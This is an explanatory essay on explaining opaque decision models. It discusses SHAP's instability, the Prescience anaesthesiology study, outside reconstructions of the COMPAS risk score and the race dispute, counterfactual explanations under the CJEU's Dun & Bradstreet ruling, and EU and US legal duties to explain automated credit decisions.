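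The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Larger background samples help but take longer to compute. Even with 100 background cases, explaining 9,000 cases from one data set took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Condensing the background into a few typical cases by clustering made the runs agree better, but the results could differ sharply from those for the full background data, because SHAP was then comparing each case with a different background. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating one SHAP output as a draw from a range of possible outputs. A lender could at least run the explainer several times and report only the reasons that keep appearing, or fix a baseline that suits the applicant's question and publish it.

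### A test with anaesthesiologists

In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) tested a predictor and a separate explainer with doctors. Hypoxemia is low blood oxygen, and they counted an episode whenever oxygen saturation fell to 92 per cent or lower. Monitors show a fall only once it has begun, but anaesthesiologists would prefer to act earlier.

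The researchers built a system called Prescience from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Its predictor combined many decision trees and used nearly 4,000 features. One version estimated before an operation whether hypoxemia would occur at any point, and another estimated during the operation whether it would occur in the next five minutes. The explainer divided each estimate among the features. In one example, the odds of hypoxemia were 2.4 times the normal level. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4 and other factors together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. These effects multiply because the attributions add up on a logarithmic scale, and converting them back to odds turns the sum into a product.

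Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk of hypoxemia in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had Prescience's help on only half of each set, so nobody judged the same case both with and without it. The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxemia gets a higher risk estimate than one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

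| | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Doctors with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large for both tasks and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Lundberg and colleagues estimate that if doctors now anticipate 15 per cent of episodes, they could anticipate 30 per cent with Prescience, which is about 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States.

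The study does not show how much the explanations contributed, because no group of doctors saw Prescience's risk estimate without its explanation. The last row of the table suggests that much of the benefit came from the estimate itself, since the doctors did better the closer they stayed to it and were more often wrong than right when they moved away from it. The doctors with Prescience did not beat it, as they might have if the explanations had helped them spot its mistakes. The explanations could still help doctors choose what to do about a risk, since about 20 per cent of the predicted risk depended on drugs and settings they controlled, but the replays tested only prediction.

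The attributions also showed how the model used particular inputs, which its accuracy could not show. For predictions made before surgery, the model relied partly on which hospital the patient was in. One of the two hospitals was a major trauma centre with sicker patients, so this was a reasonable clue for those two but might mislead at a third. The model also associated high levels of inhaled oxygen with a higher risk of hypoxemia. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this could reflect differences between patients that the records did not capture. A doctor who turned the oxygen down because of this association would be mistaking a correlation for a cause.

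Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. Nine years later, in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found that SHAP had become the dominant explainer in the field, but hospitals had hardly adopted the prediction models at the bedside. They still listed prospective trials among the critical gaps.

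## COMPAS: working out what a secret risk score depends on

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), keeps the formula secret. Outside researchers had thousands of past scores and some of the information behind them, but they could not run the program on new cases. TREPAN, LIME and KernelSHAP all need to query the model they explain, so the researchers had to fit their own models to the existing data. Their conclusions about race depended heavily on the kind of model they chose.

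### ProPublica's regression

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

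The best-known result is that COMPAS made different mistakes for black and white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, it had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants and 23 per cent of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 per cent of the black defendants and 48 per cent of the white defendants as low risk. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's main story (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), called the software biased against black people. *Response to ProPublica*, from equivant, countered that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures partly support this, since 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants rated medium or high risk were arrested again.

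Black and white defendants in the county also differed in age and criminal record, so ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 cases to allow for this. With p as the probability of a medium or high score, the formula was

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × black + 1.308 × under 25 − 1.356 × over 45 + 0.269 × number of prior offences + other terms

The other terms covered sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. COMPAS can't use reoffending within those two years, because it happens after the score is assigned. ProPublica included it to check whether real differences in risk could account for the gap between the races.

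They did not. In this formula, being black raised the chance of a higher score as much as 1.8 extra prior offences did. For a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the probability of a medium or high score is 17.9 per cent. For an otherwise identical black man it is 25.9 per cent, which is 45 per cent higher and matches the figure ProPublica published. That 45 per cent depends on the starting probability, though. If both men had ten prior offences, the probabilities would be 76 and 84 per cent, so the black man's would be only about a tenth higher.

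Northpointe objected that the regression had the wrong form. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the aim was to find a relationship between race and high scores, not to predict who would reoffend, and that age, sex and criminal history could not explain the gap. But this last conclusion holds only if the regression modeled the effects of those features correctly, and it modeled age very crudely.

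### Reading the age curve from the lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which presents the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

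The weights are secret. The last three inputs are subscales, each combining several answers from a questionnaire. The formula produces a raw score, which the program converts to the scale from 1 to 10. A second score, for reoffending in general, uses different subscales but the same two age variables.

The record lacked all 12 answers used for the vocation and education subscale and all 10 used for the substance abuse subscale, which makes an ordinary regression risky. If young defendants are more often out of work, for example, a regression without the employment answers will attribute the effect of those answers to age.

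Rudin and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that the inputs contribute separately and that only the two age variables can lower a score. Under these assumptions, a 30-year-old with no criminal record before the current arrest and the lowest-risk answer to every question gets nothing from the subscales. This person's score consists only of the age terms, and no other 30-year-old can score less. If the data include somebody like this at most ages, the lowest scores will show how the score depends on age, even though much of the questionnaire is missing.

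This line was curved, although the guide's formula implies that it should be straight. The lowest general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The violent score dropped much faster at first, by 0.205 points a year until about 22, and by only 0.026 a year after 48.

In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply to commentators, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote Northpointe's response that the guide's formula was "clearly informal" and left out transformations of the variables. This removes the main reason to doubt the curve, though it doesn't confirm it.

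The next step was to subtract the curve from every score and try to predict the remainder from criminal history, first without race and then with it. The table gives each model's typical error (root mean square error) in raw-score points.

| | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score, without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
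| General score, with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Violent score, without race | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violent score, with race | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

Knowing a defendant's race reduced the error by only 2 or 3 per cent. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

### How the age groups could create a race effect

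ProPublica's regression put defendants into three age groups and did not account for age differences within each group. One group covered ages 25 to 45, and according to the reconstructed curve, the general score falls by almost 0.9 points over that range.

This matters because the black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. If a score depended only on age and followed the reconstructed curve, and every black defendant were 27 and every white defendant 33, the black defendants would score −1.69 and the white defendants −2.03. Both ages fall in the middle group, so a regression with ProPublica's age groups would attribute the whole difference of 0.34 points to race. Subtracting the curve from the scores first would remove that difference.

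The example shows only that the age groups could have produced the race effect. Besides changing the age term, Rudin and colleagues used raw scores instead of two risk categories, included more details of criminal history, and judged race by how much it improved predictions instead of by the size of its coefficient. It is hard to tell how much of the 0.477 was due to the age groups without rerunning ProPublica's regression with only the age term changed.

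The two results also conflict less than they seem to. ProPublica reported that the effect of race was statistically significant, and Rudin and colleagues reported that it was small. Adding race lowered the error in all eight comparisons, and in the linear model for the general score it removed nearly 4 per cent of the remaining squared error. With thousands of defendants, an effect of that size can easily be statistically significant while adding little to predictive accuracy.

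### What the record could not settle

Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder. COMPAS may give it little weight, which would be odd in a score meant to predict crime. But Northpointe pointed out that the program counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the scores showed a clearer lower edge, so the weak link to criminal history seems to have come at least partly from their data.

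The missing questionnaire answers may account for much of the rest. One question asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could easily be related to race. Critics often say that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged that the violent score uses at most 26 inputs, which is still more than outsiders could see.

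Some individual scores may also be wrong. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, scored 1 for violence, the lowest possible score. Either the formula can give such a person a 1 or somebody entered his history incorrectly, and we can't tell which from the record.

Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who discovered a mistake on his COMPAS form after he was denied parole. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Running the program once more with the correct answer would have shown whether it had.

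ProPublica checked 400 cases in its data and found that in nearly 4 per cent the score was matched to the wrong criminal record. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake in the files on reoffending within two years. Those files matter less for reconstructing the score than for comparing it with what defendants later did. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns of many measurement errors and biases in pretrial data of this kind.

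### Distill-and-Compare

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method based on that comparison, which also works from records alone. It trains two models on the same people and the same features. The mimic model learns to predict the black box's scores, and the outcome model learns to predict what happened. Where the two models differ, the black box may be using a feature differently from how the outcomes suggest it should.

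The two models need a form that makes them easy to compare. Tan and colleagues used a sum of curves:

prediction = constant + h₁(feature 1) + h₂(feature 2) + …

Each curve h can take almost any shape, and the full version also has terms for pairs of features. To compare how the two models treat age, an auditor subtracts one age curve from the other and checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Two decision trees would be much harder to compare, because they might split the data in completely different ways.

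Tan and colleagues first tested the method on scores they already knew something about. One score estimated whether a person stopped by the New York police was carrying a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered those three numbers and gave zero to every other feature. A mimic model of a Chicago police score gave no weight to the eight features the police said they did not use, including race and sex.

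On COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models agreed closely about prior offences, and about age between 20 and 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

- **Race:** the mimic model gave black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes warranted.
- **Sex:** it gave women more risk than the outcomes warranted, and men less.
- **Ages 18 and 19:** it rated these defendants as low risk, although the outcome model put their risk at or near the highest.

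The result for teenagers conflicts with Rudin and colleagues' curve, which is highest for the youngest defendants. The mimic model's age curve can reflect the effects of unrecorded questionnaire answers, and teenagers may have had less time to accumulate the problems the questionnaire covers. Rudin and colleagues' method, which is based on the lowest scores, is designed to exclude those effects. The mimic model also had few teenagers to learn from, since only 3 per cent of the defendants were between 18 and 20.

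The same weakness applies to the race result, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for it. Suppose COMPAS uses drug addiction, which the record lacks, and addiction also makes reoffending more likely. The mimic model will then tend to mispredict addicted defendants' scores, and the outcome model will tend to mispredict whether they reoffend. A positive correlation between the two models' errors therefore suggests that an important feature is missing. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and close to zero for the New York and Chicago scores and a lending company's risk score.

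These correlations are small, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. No mimic model, however flexible, got its typical error below about 2 points on the ten-point scale. If scores were spread evenly, guessing the average every time would give an error of 2.9. Adding 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem. The correlation test can only detect missing features that also predict reoffending. It would miss an answer that COMPAS relied on but that had nothing to do with reoffending, which would be the hardest kind of input to defend.

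### Partial dependence and permutation importance

Two standard tools describe how a model uses a feature across a whole population. Partial dependence is the average prediction as one feature varies. To compute it, an analyst sets the feature to the same value for everybody, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the results, then repeats this for other values:

partial dependence at v = average of f(v, each person's other features)

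Partial dependence can give a different answer from comparing groups. In the toy lender's four-row record, high debt and missed payments always occur together. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, those with a missed payment score 30 on average and the others score 70, a gap of 40 points. Partial dependence gives 45 and 65, a gap of 20, because it changes the missed payment without changing the debt. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how much the effect of a missed payment depends on debt.

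Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy falls after shuffling one feature's values among the people in the data. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall distribution but removes its information about each individual. Suppose all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common and the lender's decisions are always right. Shuffling missed payments changes the entry for half the applicants on average, and the decision changes for half of those. Accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent, so the importance is 25 points. Shuffling either of the other features has the same effect.

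Shuffling a feature differs from retraining the model without it. A retrained model can often use related features instead, so its accuracy shows whether the feature was replaceable rather than whether the original model relied on it. But shuffling creates the same kind of unrealistic inputs as independent filling does in SHAP.

Both tools require querying the model, because they create combinations of inputs that may not appear in the recorded data. Researchers could apply them only to a surrogate for COMPAS, so the results would describe the surrogate rather than COMPAS.

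### Model class reliance

Any single surrogate may be misleading because others can fit the record equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore proposed measuring a feature's importance across all of them. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

model reliance = error after shuffling the feature / error before shuffling

A value of 1 means shuffling makes no difference to the error, and 2 means it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all well-performing models of a chosen kind. A model performs well if its error is no more than a set amount above that of a reference model.

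Two rules fit the lender's four-row record without error, one based on debt and the other on missed payments. With no errors, the ratio would involve dividing by zero, but Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference. Shuffling missed payments doesn't change the debt rule's accuracy, but it lowers the payment rule's accuracy by 50 points. An analyst who had found only one of these rules would report either that missed payments didn't matter or that they were all that mattered. The range of 0 to 50 is less precise, but it contains the lender's true reliance on missed payments in this record, which is 25.

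Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to the violent recidivism scores of 3,373 black and white defendants. They used a flexible family of smooth models and accepted those whose error was at most about 10 per cent higher than the reference model's.

| Reliance on | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| All well-performing models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
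| Range allowing for sampling error | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every accurate model relied substantially on age and criminal history, but some ignored race and sex. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play anywhere from no role to a modest role in the score. Race and sex hardly mattered in the reference model, but shuffling them could raise the error by as much as 56 per cent in another model that predicts the scores almost as well.

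The range applies to COMPAS itself only if the family includes at least one accurate model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded stand-ins for them. Only Northpointe could check this. The result treats race and sex as a pair, so it gives no separate figure for race. It agrees with the reconstruction by Rudin, Wang and Coker, but the two papers are not fully independent because they share an author and use data from the same county.

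### "The score differs by race" and "the model uses race"

The dispute was about whether COMPAS depends on race indirectly, through features other than age and criminal history. Nobody in the dispute claimed that it takes race as a direct input. Scores and errors clearly differ by race, but that is a separate issue.

A model can produce such differences without any information about race. In an early version of their paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested a rule that predicts a new arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom it flagged, was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, because more of them were young. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points for COMPAS, about twice as large, so Rudin, Wang and Coker overstate the match when they describe a model based on age alone as being as "unfair" as COMPAS.

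Differences in arrest rates also push the false positive rates apart:

false positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × s

Here r is the share of a group with a new arrest, v is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, and s is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score flagged. In ProPublica's data, r was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Even if v and s had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right about their own measures, because a score cannot equalise all of these measures when the groups' arrest rates differ.

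The disparity can matter even if the formula never uses race. A defendant kept in jail because of a mistaken score suffers the same harm whichever input caused the mistake. The arrest data may also be biased. Fisher and colleagues note that if the police arrest black people disproportionately for minor and drug offences, the number of prior offences partly reflects policing. A score can then reproduce that bias through an input that looks neutral. Tan and colleagues add that removing race from a model does not remove bias from the outcomes it learns to predict, and makes the bias harder to find by spreading it across features related to race.

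Ignoring a characteristic can even make a score unfair. Among defendants rated high risk, 48 per cent of the women and 61 per cent of the men reoffended within two years, so the same label overstated the women's risk relative to the men's. Northpointe sells a version of COMPAS designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Knowing the source of a disparity helps in deciding what to do about it. If a formula uses race, its owner can remove race, but if the disparity comes from age and prior offences, removing race changes nothing, and the court has to decide how much those features should count. Rudin and colleagues argue that a public formula would make this easier to debate, and they point to a three-rule model that predicts about as well as COMPAS.

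## A refused phone contract: telling people what would have changed the decision

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found that her finances were not good enough. Like the defendants scored by COMPAS, CK could not inspect the formula, but she had a legal right to some explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing.

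The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the meaning of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It said an explanation could be sufficient if it told people how different data about them would have changed the result.

### What the court required

Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that the company had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". That information made her credit look very good, which contradicted the assessment used to refuse her the phone contract. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had met its duty, even though the company had disclosed nothing more.

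CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what she should receive. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she was assigned for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to supply the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

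The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to learn, in concise and plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, including which data the company had used. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining this. A formula alone would not satisfy the duty, and neither would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company did not have to disclose its full algorithm, but it did have to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one it had sent her.

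Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected the rest. Austrian law supported this, since it generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it.

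### A small change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation more than seven years earlier, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. For example, a lender might tell someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change before applying again. They also pointed out that a company can produce them without having to explain a complex system's internal logic to non-experts.

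To find a counterfactual, a program looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed data, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving far from the person's actual data. The program raises λ, the weight on the first penalty, until the output is close enough to the target.

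The toy lender shows why λ has to rise. Here a loan is coded as 1, a refusal as 0, and the distance d is the number of features changed. For the refused applicant, changing nothing gives a loss of λ, because the output misses its target by 1. Clearing the debt gives a loss of 1, because it hits the target with one change. If λ is 0.5, changing nothing has the lowest loss, but it doesn't explain the refusal. Once λ is above 1, clearing the debt has a lower loss than changing nothing.

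Real features come in different units, so Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that puts them on a common scale:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |change in the feature| / MAD of the feature

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature typically varies in the data. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD makes a change of £5,000 in income comparable with a change of five years in a job. Adding up the absolute changes, instead of their squares, favours explanations that change only a few features and are therefore easier to read.

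Wachter and colleagues searched by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes move the output fastest. An outsider can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly and recording the new output. This fails if the model returns only "grant" or "refuse", because small changes usually don't change the answer. The simplest alternative is to try changing each feature alone, then every pair. With thirty yes-or-no features, that takes 30 queries and then 435 more. Other programs use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the most promising candidates. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that most such methods find a close counterfactual, not necessarily the closest.

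### Two equally short answers

For the refused applicant, who has a steady income, high debt and a missed payment, the search is short:

| Change | Features changed | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steady income | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| No high debt | 1 | 70 | grant |
| No missed payment | 1 | 70 | grant |
| Neither debt nor missed payment | 2 | 80 | grant |

Two explanations tie for shortest. Both are true, and the change each describes would raise the score from 40 to 70, so the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

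The choice matters because the two explanations have different uses. An applicant told "You would have got the loan without the high debt" can reduce the debt before applying again. "You would have got it without the missed payment" doesn't help with reapplying, because the applicant can't change the past, but someone who did pay on time needs to hear it to dispute the error. A lender that wants fewer complaints therefore has a reason to mention only the debt.

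A lender could also break the tie without appearing to choose, by changing how the program measures distance. If the lender counts a change in debt as half as large as a change in payment history, the program will always report the debt. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise the idea that the spread of the training data can put features on a common scale. How hard it is to pay off a debt depends on the borrower's circumstances, and the training data contain little information about those.

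One remedy is to give several counterfactuals. DiCE, a method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, searches for a set of them and rewards the set for variety. For two options that lie a distance D apart, its measure of diversity is

diversity = 1 − 1 / (1 + D)²

Two identical options score 0. "No high debt" and "no missed payment" differ in two features and score 0.89. "No high debt" and "neither problem" score 0.75 because they differ in only one feature. The method would therefore tend to show this applicant both short answers. With a real model, someone still has to decide how many options to show, and a long list would be hard to use.

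### Changes that are impossible or beside the point

Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years older. The obvious fix is to stop the program from altering features such as age, which ReasonX lets its users do. The requirement that people be able to make the suggested changes is usually called *actionability*. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) examines how to tailor this requirement to the individual, since two people with the same data may not be able to make the same changes.

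The fix is sensible for someone who wants advice, but it can hide discrimination. The expert in CK's case listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into her score. If a woman would have got the contract as a man, that gives her no useful advice but excellent grounds for a complaint, and a program that never alters sex would not reveal it.

Barocas and colleagues also warn against assuming that a change in a feature corresponds to a single action. Someone who raises their income by changing jobs also starts again at zero years with an employer, and the model may count that against them. The advice can also go out of date, since the lender may replace its model during the year an applicant spends paying off a debt.

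Other changes move the score without affecting the risk it is supposed to measure. The refused applicant could pay off the recorded debt with a loan from a relative. The lender's model would then give a score of 70, although the applicant would still owe just as much. If many people did this and later defaulted, the lender would learn to ignore the change and the advice would stop working. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup have proposed recommending only changes that make repayment itself more likely, which requires causal knowledge from outside the model.

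### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU left it to the court in Vienna to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough for CK. It said only that the court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The same ruling also required an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, which one counterfactual may not provide.

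The second lender in the discussion of SHAP ignores missed payments and scores people by 60 + 20a − 40d. Like the first lender, it gives the refused applicant 40 points and would have granted the loan without the debt. The two lenders can therefore send the same explanation even though they follow different procedures. Asking about the missed payment would distinguish them, since removing it raises the score to 70 at the first lender and leaves it at 40 at the second. People can learn quite a lot about a procedure from a few well-chosen counterfactuals, but may learn very little from the shortest one.

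Counterfactuals have an important advantage over explanations that rely on a surrogate. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model that made the decision. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it applies much less to a counterfactual. "Without the debt, the score would have been 70" is the model's output for another input, and one query can check it.

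CK could not make that query, though, and what Dun & Bradstreet told her did not match the assessment that led to the refusal. A company could likewise compute a counterfactual from an "equal weighting" formula that it had not used for the decision. The customer would have no way to notice, so somebody with access to the real system has to check. The court's procedure for trade secrets makes such a check possible, but only for people prepared to pursue a complaint.

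If my reading of the two passages together ruled out counterfactuals, it would be too strict, because the CJEU plainly had something like them in mind.

A sensible compromise is for a company to give enough counterfactuals to show which data mattered, and to derive them from the system that made the decision.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

The CJEU said the main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors are poorly suited to this. They distinguish recourse, where a person accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a better one, from contesting, where the person thinks the decision was a mistake.

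Their definitions locate the possible mistakes. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with data x will repay, and τ the lowest probability the lender accepts:

- correct decision on the data: grant if p(x) > τ
- actual decision: grant if p̂(x̃) > τ

The lender doesn't know p, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂. It may not know x either, so it uses the recorded data, x̃. Either substitution can lead to a wrong decision. Even a decision that is correct given the data can misjudge the person, because some people with a low probability of repaying would have repaid.

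Suppose the refused applicant learns that an otherwise identical person without the missed payment would have got the loan, and suppose two people this similar ought to get the same decision. One of the decisions must then be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The mistake could be the loan to the other person, in which case the refusal was right. Often neither decision is wrong, because a small difference can justify a different decision. A lender may properly refuse someone aged 17 and accept someone aged 18.

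LIME gives even weaker evidence. If it reports that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the model has probably estimated some probability badly, but the estimate may still fall on the correct side of the threshold. An anchor that conflicts with a good reason for granting the loan can show that the model decides some similar case wrongly, though not necessarily this one.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to overturn a decision:

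- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The lender trains several models by the same process, varying choices such as the random starting point. If seven out of ten refuse the applicant and three accept, a model drawn at random from that process has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person, whichever answer is correct.
- **Incorrect data.** The applicant sees the recorded data, proves that an entry is wrong and has the model run again with the right value.
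- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student accused of cheating by a program could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

The first kind is weaker than the other two. A 30 per cent chance of error is a good reason to look at a case again, but it doesn't prove that the lender should reverse the decision. Even models that all agree can be wrong if they learned from the same flawed data.

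The second kind is close to a counterfactual, except that the applicant chooses the change and can prove it is true. If the applicant can show that the "missed" payment arrived on time, a single query with the corrected record, which returns a score of 70, is enough to show that the refusal depended on the mistake. Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form but had no such query to show its effect. So counterfactuals can still help people contest decisions, but the argument shows that they need support from facts about the person.

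How strongly a counterfactual supports a challenge to a decision depends on what the challenge is supposed to achieve. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adopts a less demanding standard, under which evidence is compelling if it shows a serious possibility of error and should therefore trigger a review. A strange counterfactual could meet that standard without proving that the decision was wrong. This seems the better test for a first complaint, since a refused customer rarely has enough information to prove an error before somebody reviews the file.

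Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three kinds of evidence. For example, it lets them express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts. The CJEU has not interpreted it that broadly. Lenders would also face real costs, such as training extra models. Unlimited queries could expose a trade secret, since eight would reveal the toy lender's entire table. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting the affected person choose a limited number of relevant queries.

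### Legal duties in late 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. If an organisation uses an AI system in certain high-risk categories to make a decision about someone, that person can ask it to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee approve the model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

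It is unclear whether borrowers can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the high-risk obligations for systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so on a literal reading Article 86 already applies.

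Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027. A borrower could reply that the legislators listed the provisions they wanted to delay and did not include Article 86. Either way, the GDPR right applies in the meantime.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under the rule, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). This wording is close to the CJEU's "actually applied", but the American duty concerns factors rather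 than the procedure. A notice that lists high debt and a missed payment could satisfy that duty without stating what would have changed the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had issued guidance on how the duty applies to AI. In May 2025 it withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), which covered complex algorithms. Its website marks *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) as archived. That circular warned lenders not to pick reasons from a standard checklist unless those reasons were specific and accurate. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the statute or the regulation, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but they have less official help in working out what that means for a complex model.

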